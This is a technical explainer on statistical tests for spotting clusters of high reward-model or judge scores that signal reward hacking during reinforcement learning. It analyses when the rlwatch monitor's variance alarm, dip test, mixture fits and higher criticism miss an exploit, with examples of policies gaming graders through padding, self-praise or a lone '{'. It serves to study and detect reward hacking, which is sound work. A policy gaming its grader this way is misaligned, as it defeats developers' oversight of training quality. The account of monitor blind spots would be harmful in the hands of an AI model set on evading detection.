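# Statistical tests for separated clusters of high scores in reward model and language-model judge scores

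## What a separated cluster of high scores is

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes several outputs for each prompt and a grader gives each output a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The score is a proxy for quality, and sometimes the policy produces a kind of output, called an exploit, that scores high without being good. Training makes the exploit more common because the algorithm uses only the score. Researchers call this reward hacking.

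If the grader gives continuous scores, outputs that exploit it can form a separate cluster above the scores of the policy's other outputs. The cluster may appear when there are only a handful of exploits per step. Statisticians have studied small groups hidden in larger samples for over a century, and several of their tests could in principle detect such a cluster early.

### How a grader's scores drive training

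A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It learns to score the chosen answer higher. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that rates an output, often using a written rubric. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer instead, and the score is then pass or fail.

The training objective has much the same form in each case. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write it for reward models as

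maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of output y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and outputs, and π is the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty slows the policy's approach to an exploit but does not rule it out, and some runs omit the penalty. The reference policy is also useful for monitoring because it was not trained against the grader, so its scores show roughly what ordinary scores look like.

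Many current runs use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each output. If fifteen outputs in a group of 16 score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is an exploit that scores 4, the exploit's advantage is about 2.7. In a group of 16 without exploits, the best output's advantage is about 1.8 on average. Training therefore reinforces a rare exploit unusually strongly each time it appears.

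Graders are open to this because developers fit them on one population of outputs and the policy then moves to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as distribution shift: optimisation can put probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where a grader may predict poorly even if it did well on the old data. Continuous scores can also differ widely between equally correct answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reward models score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles there that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not, −18.8. Training reinforces gaps like the one between Djokovic and Farah even though they don't reflect correctness.

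### The mixture and the running example

Suppose that at some training step a fraction ε of the policy's outputs use an exploit. Write F₀ for the distribution of ordinary scores and G for the distribution of exploit scores. The distribution of all scores is then a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εG

A score drawn from F comes from G, the distribution of exploit scores, with probability ε, and otherwise from F₀, the distribution of ordinary scores. We call ε the exploit share. The separation, δ, is the distance between the means of G and F₀, measured in standard deviations of ordinary scores. If a reward model's ordinary scores average 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and its exploit scores average 4.9, then δ is 4.

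The running example is a training step with 512 scores, from 32 prompts with 16 outputs each. Ordinary scores follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and exploit scores follow N(4,1). *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses the same form of mixture to study rare signals in large samples. If the share of exploit outputs, ε, is 1%, the step has about five of them. Roughly four of those score above 3, while 512 ordinary outputs would produce fewer than one score that high on average.

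It is reasonable to look for clusters that contain about 1% of responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled a small policy before training and found that 19 of 174,760 responses (about 0.01%) matched any of 14 known exploit patterns. At that rate, a batch of 512 would contain an exploit about once every 18 steps, and their control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. They then planted the patterns by fine-tuning. In their main runs, no pattern spread during training unless the starting policy produced at least 1.92 accepted instances per 256 responses (0.75%). Their judges gave pass/fail verdicts, so the 1% figure is at best a rough guide for continuous scores.

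The mixture is a model of training, and its closest experimental counterpart has the mixture built in. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment that scores each output with a clean judge's rating plus a bonus of 0.5 if the output shows a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. Outputs therefore fall into two groups, those with the feature and those without. Whether a gap opens between the groups' scores depends on how widely the clean ratings spread. If outputs with the feature otherwise resemble the rest, δ is 0.5 divided by the standard deviation of the clean ratings. A standard deviation of 0.125 gives a δ of 4, and one of 0.25 gives a δ of 2.

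### Why the average barely moves

Most developers watch the average score first. At ε = 1% and δ = 4, the exploit raises it by εδ = 0.04. The average of 512 ordinary scores already varies from step to step with a standard error of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, which is larger than the exploit's effect.

The variance does better. It becomes 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ², which is 1.158, a rise of about 16%. An output that scores 4 adds 4 to the sum of the scores but 16 to the sum of their squares. Calculated values for other shares, all at δ = 4, look like this:

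| Exploit share | Exploit outputs in 512 | Shift in mean | Shift in standard errors | Rise in variance | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 10.2 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 31% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 25.6 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 76% | 12 |

Donoho and Jin give a general version of the problem. When the number of unusual values is well below the square root of the sample size (about 23 for 512 scores), their effect on sums over the whole sample is too small to notice. The variance is also such a sum, and it avoids this problem in the running example only because δ² is large. At δ = 2, the same 1% share would raise the variance by 4%, which is well within the noise.

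An average also doesn't show which outputs produced a gain. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports several reward designs under which the training reward rose, but the gains fell disproportionately on outputs that a separate correctness check rejected.

### P-values, power and delay

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the step contains no exploit and all 512 scores come from F₀. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the average for a step is 0.09. Ordinary scores alone produce an average at least that high about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the step contains no exploit, which also depends on how common exploits are.

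A monitor fires when the p-value drops below a chosen threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often it fires when no exploit is present, measured over either one step or a whole run. Donoho and Jin retell the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Similarly, a monitor that tests every step at the 5% level has 15 expected false alarms in a run of 300 steps.

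Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when an exploit of a given share and separation is present. In the running example at ε = 1%, a test on the average score with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step has a power of about 25%.

Detection delay is the time from the first appearance of the exploit to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the measured fall in true quality, when a developer can still act before the fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical training run in which the proxy score and an independent measure of quality rose together until about step 240. Quality then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. An alarm at step 200 would have given a lead time of about 40 steps, but an alarm at step 300 would have come about 60 steps too late, however short its detection delay.

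### When no separate cluster forms

A distribution that combines two groups can have a single peak. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) shows this for the heights of men and women together, the textbook example of a two-peaked distribution. In survey data on Americans in their twenties, the averages differ by 5.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.75 inches, and the theoretical curve for the two sexes combined has one peak. If two groups have equal size and spread, their averages must differ by more than two standard deviations to produce two peaks. With a 30/70 split, the required difference rises to about 2.7 standard deviations.

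The split between exploits and ordinary outputs is far more uneven than that. *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) gives the exact condition for two bell curves of equal spread to produce two peaks. When exploits are the minority, a second peak appears only if ε/(1 − ε) exceeds x² · exp(δ²/2 − δx), where x = (δ + √(δ² − 4))/2. The required share is 19% at δ = 3, 1.35% at δ = 4 and 0.024% at δ = 5. The running example, at ε = 1%, therefore has only a shoulder on the right-hand slope, and the underlying curve would need about seven exploit outputs in 512 to have a second peak. This puts a test that looks for peaks at a disadvantage to one that looks for an excess of high scores.

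A pass/fail grader gives a wrongly accepted answer the same score as a correct one, so wrong answers can't form a separate cluster above the ordinary scores. Lyu and colleagues found a judge that accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against fallible automatic checkers, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The variance of a pass/fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it fell from 0.21 to under 0.01 over that run, and an alarm set to fire on rising variance would never have gone off.

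Judges that rate on a scale can come close to the same condition. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots several judges' ratings of mathematical solutions on a scale of 1 to 10. Two judges from the GPT-OSS family used most of the range, but two Qwen judges put most of their ratings near 10. If ordinary ratings average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.8, no exploit can score more than 1.25 standard deviations above that average. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited judges on a nine-point scale and found that one, Llama-3.3-70B, gave nearly constant scores. It scored the two responses differently in only 5.1% of the pairs that human workers had rated differently. Whole-number ratings can also produce false separation, because a test designed for continuous scores may flag the gaps between integers.

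An exploit can also raise all scores a little at a time. Padding is the usual example, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists verbosity among the surface features that graders tend to over-reward. If every output grows slightly longer at each step and gains 0.01 in score, then after 400 steps the whole distribution has moved up four standard deviations without changing shape or ever forming a cluster. This drift is easy to see in the average, but real improvement would look the same. In contrast, when an exploit slowly becomes more common but each output either earns the bonus or does not, the scores remain a mixture of two groups. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues saw one such exploit, a rigid output format, take about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence.

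### When a second peak is innocent

A batch of 512 scores pools 32 prompts, and answers to easy prompts may all score high while answers to hard ones score low. Reward model scores can also differ between prompts for reasons other than difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that standard training on pairs of answers uses only score differences within a prompt. A model could therefore add any constant to all the scores for one prompt and fit its training data equally well. Suppose 28 of the 32 prompts have ordinary scores centred on 0 and the other four have ordinary scores centred on 4. One score in eight then belongs to a clear second peak, even though no output is an exploit. Comparing outputs within each prompt removes the effect of these differences between prompts.

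It does not remove all of them. The correct Wimbledon answers scored 18 points apart within a single prompt. A policy that has learned to solve a problem it used to fail can also produce a few outputs that score far above their neighbours, and at that stage the scores may look just like those of a new exploit.

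## A training monitor built on a dip test and a variance alarm

rlwatch is an open-source Python library that reads a training run's metrics at every step and sends an alert, by email or Slack for example, when one of them looks wrong. One of its detectors, documented in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, watches for the situation in which some outputs exploit the grader and others do not. It has two alarms, one for scores that spread out and one for scores that split into two clusters.

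The first alarm uses the variance of each step's scores. By default, rlwatch ignores the first 50 steps, computes a baseline variance from the next 20 and then freezes it. It sends a warning when the variance exceeds 3 times the baseline and a critical alert above 6 times. A rolling baseline silently follows slow drift, according to rlwatch's *Detectors*, so an exploit that took hundreds of steps to spread would raise the baseline it is compared with.

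The second alarm is Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a sample comes from a distribution with a single peak. rlwatch runs it on a buffer of up to 200 individual scores and sends a warning when the p-value is below 0.05. The test doesn't run if a developer logs only the standard deviation of the scores. If the separate diptest package isn't installed, rlwatch uses an approximation that its documentation describes as unreliable for borderline cases.

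The documentation describes these default settings but gives no measured detection rates for either alarm. The launch post demonstrates a simulated run and a small GPT-2 run with a deliberately bad learning rate, but both show a different failure, in which the policy's outputs become nearly identical. The running example can still show what each alarm could detect in principle.

### The smallest share the variance alarm can see

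The variance of all scores, 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ², reaches 3 times the baseline of 1 when the exploit adds 2:

ε(1 − ε)δ² = 2

At δ = 4 this gives ε = 14.6%, or about 75 exploit outputs in a step of 512. By then the average score has risen by 0.59, or 13 standard errors, so a developer tracking only the average would have seen it rise much earlier.

The critical alert can't fire in the running example. The product ε(1 − ε) is largest at an even split, where it equals 0.25, so at δ = 4 the variance never exceeds 5 times the baseline. For the same reason, the warning needs a separation of at least 2.83. In CHERRL, the training environment of Wang and colleagues, δ could easily be as low as 2. The variance could then double at most, so neither alert would fire, however common the exploit became. The variance also falls once exploits are the majority, and at δ = 4 it drops back below the warning level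 when ε passes 85%.

The factor of 3 is much higher than needed to prevent chance warnings in a batch of this size. The variance of 512 normal scores has a standard error of about 0.063, so the warning level is 32 standard errors above the baseline. A warning at 1.2 times the baseline would go off by chance on about one step in 800, and at δ = 4 the expected variance would reach that level at an exploit share of 1.3%. But unlike in the running example, the spread of real scores changes as prompts change and as the policy learns, and a threshold of 1.2 would trigger warnings on those changes too.

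Real improvement can greatly increase the variance of pass/fail rewards. If the pass rate rises from 2% to 10%, the variance grows by a factor of 4.6, whether or not the new passes are deserved. rlwatch recommends a higher multiplier for such rewards.

Pooling all prompts makes the alarm less sensitive than the 14.6% figure suggests. Suppose the average score differs between prompts with a variance of 1, on top of the variance of 1 among outputs for the same prompt. The baseline is then 2 and the warning level 6, and an exploit that adds 4 points raises the variance to that level only when it appears in 50% of outputs. Measuring the variance within each prompt avoids this.

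The other is contamination of the baseline. If the exploit is already present when rlwatch computes the baseline, it also raises the warning level. At δ = 4, an exploit share of 4.4% during those 20 steps is enough to push the warning level above 5, the highest variance the mixture can produce, so the alarm can never fire for that exploit.

### How the dip test works

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) proposed a measure of how far a sample is from having one peak.

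1. Draw the empirical distribution function of the scores. Its height at any value x is the fraction of scores at or below x. For 200 different scores it is a staircase with 200 steps, each 0.005 high.
2. Consider every distribution function that has a single peak. The slope of a distribution function is the density at that point, so a single-peaked one gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
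3. For each of these curves, find the largest vertical gap between the curve and the staircase.
4. Take the curve for which this largest gap is smallest. That gap is the dip.

For four scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the staircase jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the first value, stays flat, and jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the second. A single-peaked distribution function can jump only once, at its peak, so it must cross one of these two jumps without jumping itself. It comes closest by crossing at the middle, which leaves a gap of 0.25 above and below. The dip is therefore 0.25, and MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout, proves that no sample can have a larger one. The smallest possible dip for n different scores is 1/(2n), or 0.0025 for 200 scores.

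With an exploit cluster, the staircase rises steeply through the ordinary scores, flattens in the gap and then steepens again. A single-peaked curve with its peak at the ordinary scores can't steepen again, so it has to run roughly straight across the gap and the cluster. If that straight line is drawn along the top of the staircase, the dip is half the greatest distance between the line and the staircase below it.

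### Calibration against the uniform distribution

Converting a dip into a p-value requires knowing how large the dip gets by chance when the true distribution has one peak, and that depends on the distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan used the uniform distribution, which is flat between two limits. It barely counts as single-peaked because no point is higher than any other, so any chance bunching of the data looks like an extra bump. They describe it as the least favourable single-peaked case in large samples, meaning the hardest to distinguish from a distribution with several peaks. The MIT handout lists this claim as a conjecture.

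Software looks up the p-value in a table. The table in the diptest package, documented by Maechler and Ringach (2025) in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, was built from 1,000,001 simulated uniform samples at each of a range of sample sizes. The p-value is the fraction of uniform samples with a dip at least as large as the one observed. The 5% threshold for 200 scores is a dip of about 0.037, according to a formula in the MIT course notes.

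Bell-shaped data rarely produce a dip that large. The density of a normal curve falls away from its peak, so chance bunching has to be strong enough to offset that fall before it can produce a second bump. Dips are therefore smaller in normal samples than in uniform ones, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a much lower actual rate on normal data.

Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, measured how often the dip test gives false alarms. They drew 500 samples of 200 values from each of ten single-peaked distributions and tested every sample at the 5% level. The test gave no false alarms for seven of the distributions and flagged at most 0.8% of samples from each of the other three. A low false-alarm rate is useful for a monitor that tests at every step, but it comes with less power to detect a real second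 peak. On samples of the same size from five two-peaked distributions, the detection rate was 100% for one and 49%, 24%, 10% and 0% for the others.

Of the five distributions, the one that the dip test missed every time had a small second peak, so it most resembles an early exploit. Hall and York's test, which measures how much smoothing the data needs before only one peak remains, detected the second peak in every sample, but it had the advantage of being given the interval to search.

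A different calibration improves detection, but less so for small peaks. Cheng and Hall keep an equivalent of the dip statistic but simulate from a curve fitted to the shape of the data's main peak. In the same simulations, this raised the detection rate from 49% to 93% in one case and from 24% to 77% in another. The test still missed the small second peak in 95% of samples, and its false-alarm rate reached 13.6% for one of the single-peaked distributions.

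### When a second peak exists and when the test can see it

The dip test can detect the exploit cluster only if the underlying curve has a second peak. Ray and Lindsay's condition for a second peak comes from comparing two slopes. At a score x between the two means, the ordinary part of the curve falls at a rate of (1 − ε)xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and the exploit part rises at a rate of ε(δ − x)φ(δ − x). A second peak exists only if the rise exceeds the fall at some x, which at δ = 4 requires an exploit share ε above 1.35%.

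A peak in the curve can be far too small for the test to detect in 200 scores. At ε = 1.35%, the buffer contains fewer than three exploit outputs on average. The mixture's dip is also at most ε/2, however far the exploit scores lie above the ordinary ones. If the exploit fraction ε were instead spread evenly over a very wide range, with about half of it below all the scores and half above, the resulting distribution would have a single peak, and its distribution function would never differ from the mixture's by more than ε/2. For the dip to reach 0.037, the exploit share must therefore be at least 7.4%.

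At realistic separations, the required share is much higher. The table gives calculated values for two groups of equal spread. The last column shows the share at which the mixture's dip reaches 0.037, ignoring sampling noise.

| Separation δ | Second peak in the curve | Variance warning (3×) | Variance critical (6×) | Dip reaches 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never | never | never |
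| 3 | 19% | 33% | never | never |
| 4 | 1.35% | 15% | never | 44% |
| 5 | 0.024% | 8.8% | 28% | 30% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 5.9% | 17% | 23% |

Sampling noise in the dip is about 0.01 at these shares, so at δ = 4 the test has about a 50% chance of detecting the cluster when ε is around 40%. When ε is 1%, as in the running example, the test's power is practically no higher than its false-alarm rate. Running the test on all 512 scores would lower the threshold to about 0.023 and the required share to about a third.

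An even split at δ = 3 has two visible humps, so that row looks surprising, but the dip is only about 0.017. According to the diptest manual, the test usually finds no significant result in a similar example, with two groups of 50 values whose means are three standard deviations apart.

So under the running example's assumptions, the variance alarm fires well before the dip test. This fits rlwatch's description of the variance check as the primary signal. Its *Playbook*, a guide to responding to alerts, adds that the dip test can fire while the mean and variance look normal. This can happen if the ordinary scores have become less spread out since the baseline. For example, if both groups now have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their means are 1.5 apart, an even split has δ = 5. The dip test would usually detect that, but the variance is 0.65, below the baseline of 1.

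### Dip warnings without an exploit

The variance alarm compares each step with earlier steps in the run, but the dip test does not. If easy and hard prompts give the pooled scores two large, well-separated peaks from the first step, the dip test will probably fire even without an exploit. This is more likely with a buffer of 200 scores and 16 outputs per prompt, because the buffer may cover only 12 or 13 prompts.

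Whole-number ratings are a worse problem. The MIT handout proves that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common value in the sample. If a judge rates outputs from 1 to 10, and 40% of them get a 7 and 30% get an 8, the dip is at least 0.15, four times the threshold. With 200 scores, the test fires whenever the second most common rating appears 15 times or more. It also fires for a pass/fail grader with a pass rate anywhere between 7.5% and 92.5%. Tied ratings cause this, and adding a random amount of up to half a point in either direction to each rating would remove the ties.

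A false dip warning caused by tied ratings could also suppress a real variance warning for up to 100 steps. As documented, rlwatch does not repeat an alert from the same detector at the same severity within 100 steps, and both reward alarms belong to one detector. A critical alert would still be sent, but none occurs at δ = 4.

### Slow drift in the average

rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a separate detector for exploits that raise all scores a little at a time. The detector sends a warning when the average score has moved in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. It has no critical level, because learning without exploits also raises the average.

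Requiring 50 moves in a row makes the detector far less sensitive than it sounds. The padding exploit, for example, adds 0.01 to every score at each step. In a batch of 512, the average has a standard error of 0.044, and the difference between two successive averages has a standard error of 0.063. A drift of 0.01 makes the average rise on only about 56% of steps, and the chance of 50 rises in a row is less than one in a trillion. The scores would have to climb by about 0.14 per step, or nearly seven standard deviations over the 50 steps, to give even odds of a warning.

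Smoothing would make the padding exploit much more likely to trigger the warning. If the developer logged the average of the last 14 steps instead of each step's own average, the odds of the exploit triggering a warning in any 50-step stretch would be roughly even. The documentation describes no such smoothing.

### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to have applied a dip test to reward model scores during training. The test has been evaluated on simulated samples and on data from other fields, and the shares in the table were calculated for normal scores. Wang and colleagues studied detection in CHERRL, where they know when the exploit begins, but they had an AI agent search the training logs for the onset.

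The closest statistical test in the literature uses a reward model's internal representation of an output. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Responses from the language model before reinforcement learning form a cloud in that space, and responses that exploit the reward model consistently fall outside it. The method uses the chi-squared distribution to compute a p-value from each response's distance to the cloud, and flags responses with very small p-values. The proportion flagged is used to measure how severe the reward hacking is. Because the test judges each response separately, it can flag a single exploit before a second peak forms.

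## Fitting a two-part mixture to a batch of scores

The dip test detects a cluster only if it forms a second peak, but a small exploit cluster may form only a shoulder on the main peak. Fitting a mixture avoids this problem by comparing how well the batch is fitted by one bell curve and by two in unknown proportions, since two curves can fit a shoulder better than one. The two-curve fit also estimates the exploit share, the separation between the groups, and each output's probability of belonging to the upper group.

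### One round of expectation-maximisation

Karl Pearson fitted a two-part normal mixture to measurements of crabs in 1894 (Chen and Li, 2009, *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models*). The model has five unknowns: the share ε, and a mean and standard deviation for each curve. The best fit is the set of values with the highest likelihood, meaning the set that makes the observed scores most probable.

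No formula gives those values directly. Estimating the two means requires knowing which scores belong to which group, and sorting the scores requires knowing the means. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems. The E-step computes, for each score x, the probability w that it came from the upper curve:

w = ε f₁(x) / [(1 − ε) f₀(x) + ε f₁(x)]

Here f₀ and f₁ are the heights of the ordinary and upper curves at x. The M-step then re-estimates all the parameters, counting each score as a fraction w of an exploit and a fraction 1 − w of an ordinary output.

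Take eight scores, with a starting guess of ε = 20%, means of 0 and 3, and both standard deviations held at 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The E-step gives these weights:

| Score | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.528 | 0.998 |

The weights add up to 1.58, so the new share is 1.58/8, or 19.7%. Averaging the scores with weights w gives a new upper mean of 3.22, and averaging them with weights 1 − w gives a new ordinary mean of −0.06. A full fit would update the standard deviations in the same way.

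The next round uses the new values. The upper curve has moved away from the score of 2, so that score's weight falls to 0.49. After many rounds the weight settles at about a third, and the upper curve has a mean of 3.47 and a share of 17%. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but EM can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so software usually runs EM from several starting guesses.

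### A free fit or a fixed ordinary curve

A free fit estimates both curves from the batch. Alternatively, one can score many outputs from the reference policy, fit the ordinary curve to them, and hold it fixed while estimating only the exploit share and the upper curve from the batch.

The usual measure of how much the second curve helps is Λ, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two-curve and one-curve fits. In the running example at ε = 1%, Λ averages about 33 when the ordinary curve is fixed at N(0,1). If the single curve is instead fitted to the batch, it widens slightly to cover the exploit scores, and the average drops to about 27. Fixing the ordinary curve therefore makes the test modestly more sensitive. It also allows the curve to have any shape, not just a bell, because the shape can be taken from the reference scores.

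If the fixed curve is wrong, the test can report a second group that isn't there. Niu, Li and Fu (2025), in *Testing Homogeneity in a heteroscedastic contaminated normal mixture*, simulated samples of 500 ordinary scores whose true standard deviation was 0.9 or 1.1. Two tests that assumed a standard deviation of exactly 1 reported a second group in 78–83% of these samples, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Niu and colleagues' own test fixes the ordinary mean but estimates the standard deviation, and its false-alarm rate was 4.9%. When the second group made up 5% of scores, the smallest share they tested, the test detected it in 78% of samples at a separation of 2 and 19% at a separation of 1.

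Training eventually makes a fixed curve wrong. Under the training objective with a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that, for a normal mixture of scores, this leaves each curve's width σ unchanged and raises its mean by σ²/β. With σ = 1 and β = 2, ordinary scores rise by 0.5, which is 11 standard errors for a batch of 512. If the first curve were still fixed at 0, the mixture would need a second component to account for these scores. A sensible compromise is to keep the shape of the reference distribution but re-estimate its mean and standard deviation at each step.

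### Why the chi-squared threshold fails

For most statistical models, when the extra parameters are unnecessary, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. Mixtures break the conditions for this rule. If it did apply, the 5% threshold would be 5.99 for a mixture of two curves with equal spread, which has two more parameters than a single curve.

One problem is that many settings of the mixture give the same single curve. If ε = 0, the position of the second curve makes no difference, and if the two means are equal, ε makes no difference. The second curve can therefore be placed wherever chance bunching most improves the fit. According to Donoho and Jin, earlier work showed that the maximised likelihood ratio grows without limit as the sample grows, even when there is no rare group.

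Leaving both standard deviations free creates a worse problem. If the second curve is centred on the score of 4 in the example above and has a standard deviation of 0.001, its height at that score is about 400. Shrinking the standard deviation further raises the height without limit, so the "best" fit is a spike on a single output. Chen and Li also point out that a slight difference between the two means has almost the same effect on the data as a slightly larger standard deviation, so small separations are especially hard to estimate.

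Simulation can replace the chi-squared table. The parametric bootstrap works as follows:

1. Fit a single curve to the batch, and compute Λ for the batch.
2. Draw perhaps 999 artificial batches of 512 scores from that curve.
3. Fit both descriptions to each artificial batch and compute its Λ.
4. The p-value is the fraction of all 1,000 batches, counting the real one, whose Λ is at least as large as the real one's.

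*Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2019) proves that this simulation is valid for large samples. Shifting or rescaling all the scores leaves Λ unchanged in a free fit, so a monitor can use one table simulated from N(0,1) for the whole run instead of repeating the simulation at every step.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is quicker. Its penalty for each extra parameter is the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 6.24 for 512 scores. Two curves of equal spread need two more parameters than one curve, so BIC selects them when Λ exceeds 12.5. In the running example, Λ usually exceeds this threshold. But a developer can't choose BIC's false-alarm rate, and its standard justification relies on some of the same conditions that mixtures violate.

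Chen and Li's solution is a penalised likelihood-ratio test called the EM-test. One penalty keeps the standard deviations away from zero, and another the share. The test starts from a few fixed values of the share, runs a small number of EM rounds from each and takes the largest result. In large samples the statistic then follows a simple known distribution, which is chi-squared with two degrees of freedom when both standard deviations are free. For curves of equal spread, the recommended version gave false alarms in 5.0% of simulated samples of size 200, against a nominal rate of 5%.

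The recommended starting shares are 10%, 30% and 50%, which suit balanced groups. For a rare group, Chen and Li suggest 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, which would be more suitable for an exploit monitor.

### How skewed scores produce a false second group

All three methods test whether two bell curves fit the scores better than one. If ordinary scores aren't bell-shaped, two curves can fit better even when there is no exploit. Chen and Li show that when the groups are unequal in size and close together, testing for a second curve amounts to testing whether the scores are skewed, with one tail longer than the other.

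The running example at ε = 1% has a skewness of 0.5, the same as a gamma distribution with shape parameter 16, which is a smooth single-peaked curve with a slightly longer right tail. Suppose a grader's ordinary scores follow that gamma curve and no output is an exploit. A mixture of two equally wide normal curves can match the gamma curve's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) almost exactly, with about 13% of scores in an upper group 2.3 standard deviations above the rest. In a batch of 512, Λ would average around 20. BIC would usually choose two groups, and a bootstrap from a normal curve would usually reject a single group.

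The estimates help somewhat here, because a 13% group at 2.3 looks unlike a 1% group at 4. But a grader that gives a few very high innocent scores could produce something like the 1% group. A better protection is to draw the artificial batches from a distribution shaped like the reference scores instead of from a normal curve. *Homogeneity testing under finite location-scale mixtures* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2018) extends the EM-test to other families of curves, which helps if one of them fits the ordinary scores well.

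A correct shape for the pooled scores isn't always enough, because the ordinary scores may themselves form two groups. Faria and Smith sampled 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems from a model trained only on demonstrations, and scored them with a reward model. They fitted a two-part normal mixture to the scores for each problem, and report that scores for individual prompts consistently formed two groups under all three of their reward models. They suspect that reward model training causes this, because it pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. Comparing outputs within each prompt would not remove these groups.

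### The limit on detecting a rare group

Statisticians have also worked out how small a group any test could detect. Yuri Ingster found the limit for normal scores, and Jiashun Jin later derived it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). The theory writes the share as ε = n^(−b) and the separation as δ = √(2r ln n), where n is the number of scores. The boundary is

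r = b − ½ for b between ½ and ¾, and r = (1 − √(1 − b))² for b between ¾ and 1.

For 512 scores and ε = 1%, b is 0.738, so r is 0.238 and the boundary is a separation of about 1.7. The boundary rises to 2.2 for ε = 0.5% and falls to 1.3 for ε = 2%.

The most powerful test at a given point is a likelihood-ratio test that is told ε and δ in advance. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without knowing either. It converts each score to a p-value under the ordinary distribution, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and computes

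HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

HC tries every cut-off, compares the fraction of scores above it with the fraction expected by chance, and keeps the largest excess, measured in standard errors. The highest score alone pushes HC above 5 in about 3.6% of clean batches of this size, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n. For 512 scores, that means using no cut-off above 2.9. A clean batch has one score above 2.9 on average, while the running example has about 5.4, an excess of 4.4 standard errors. Donoho and Jin's approximation for clean batches puts the 5% threshold for HC at about 3.3.

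Near the boundary, for a separation δ of 1.7, the most informative cut-off is about 3.4 (2δ), which is above the exploit mean. Fewer exploit outputs score that high, but ordinary outputs do so even less often.

The boundary describes what happens as samples grow ever larger, with the share shrinking and the separation growing at the rates given above. In that limit, the best test's combined error rate tends to zero above the boundary, and no test does better than guessing below it. Neither result gives the power for a batch of 512. Direct calculation shows that the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect an exploit with a 1% share in roughly one batch in five at a separation of 1.7, and in about 96% of batches at a separation of 4. The running example is well above the boundary, but a developer who treated 1.7 as enough separation for a working monitor would miss the exploit in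 most batches.

Even far larger samples may not be enough for detection. Donoho and Jin tabulate a case inside the detectable region (r = 0.05 and b = ½) where the expected excess at the best cut-off is 1.6 standard errors for a million scores and 2.3 for ten billion. The latter is still below their theoretical threshold of 2.5 for that sample size.

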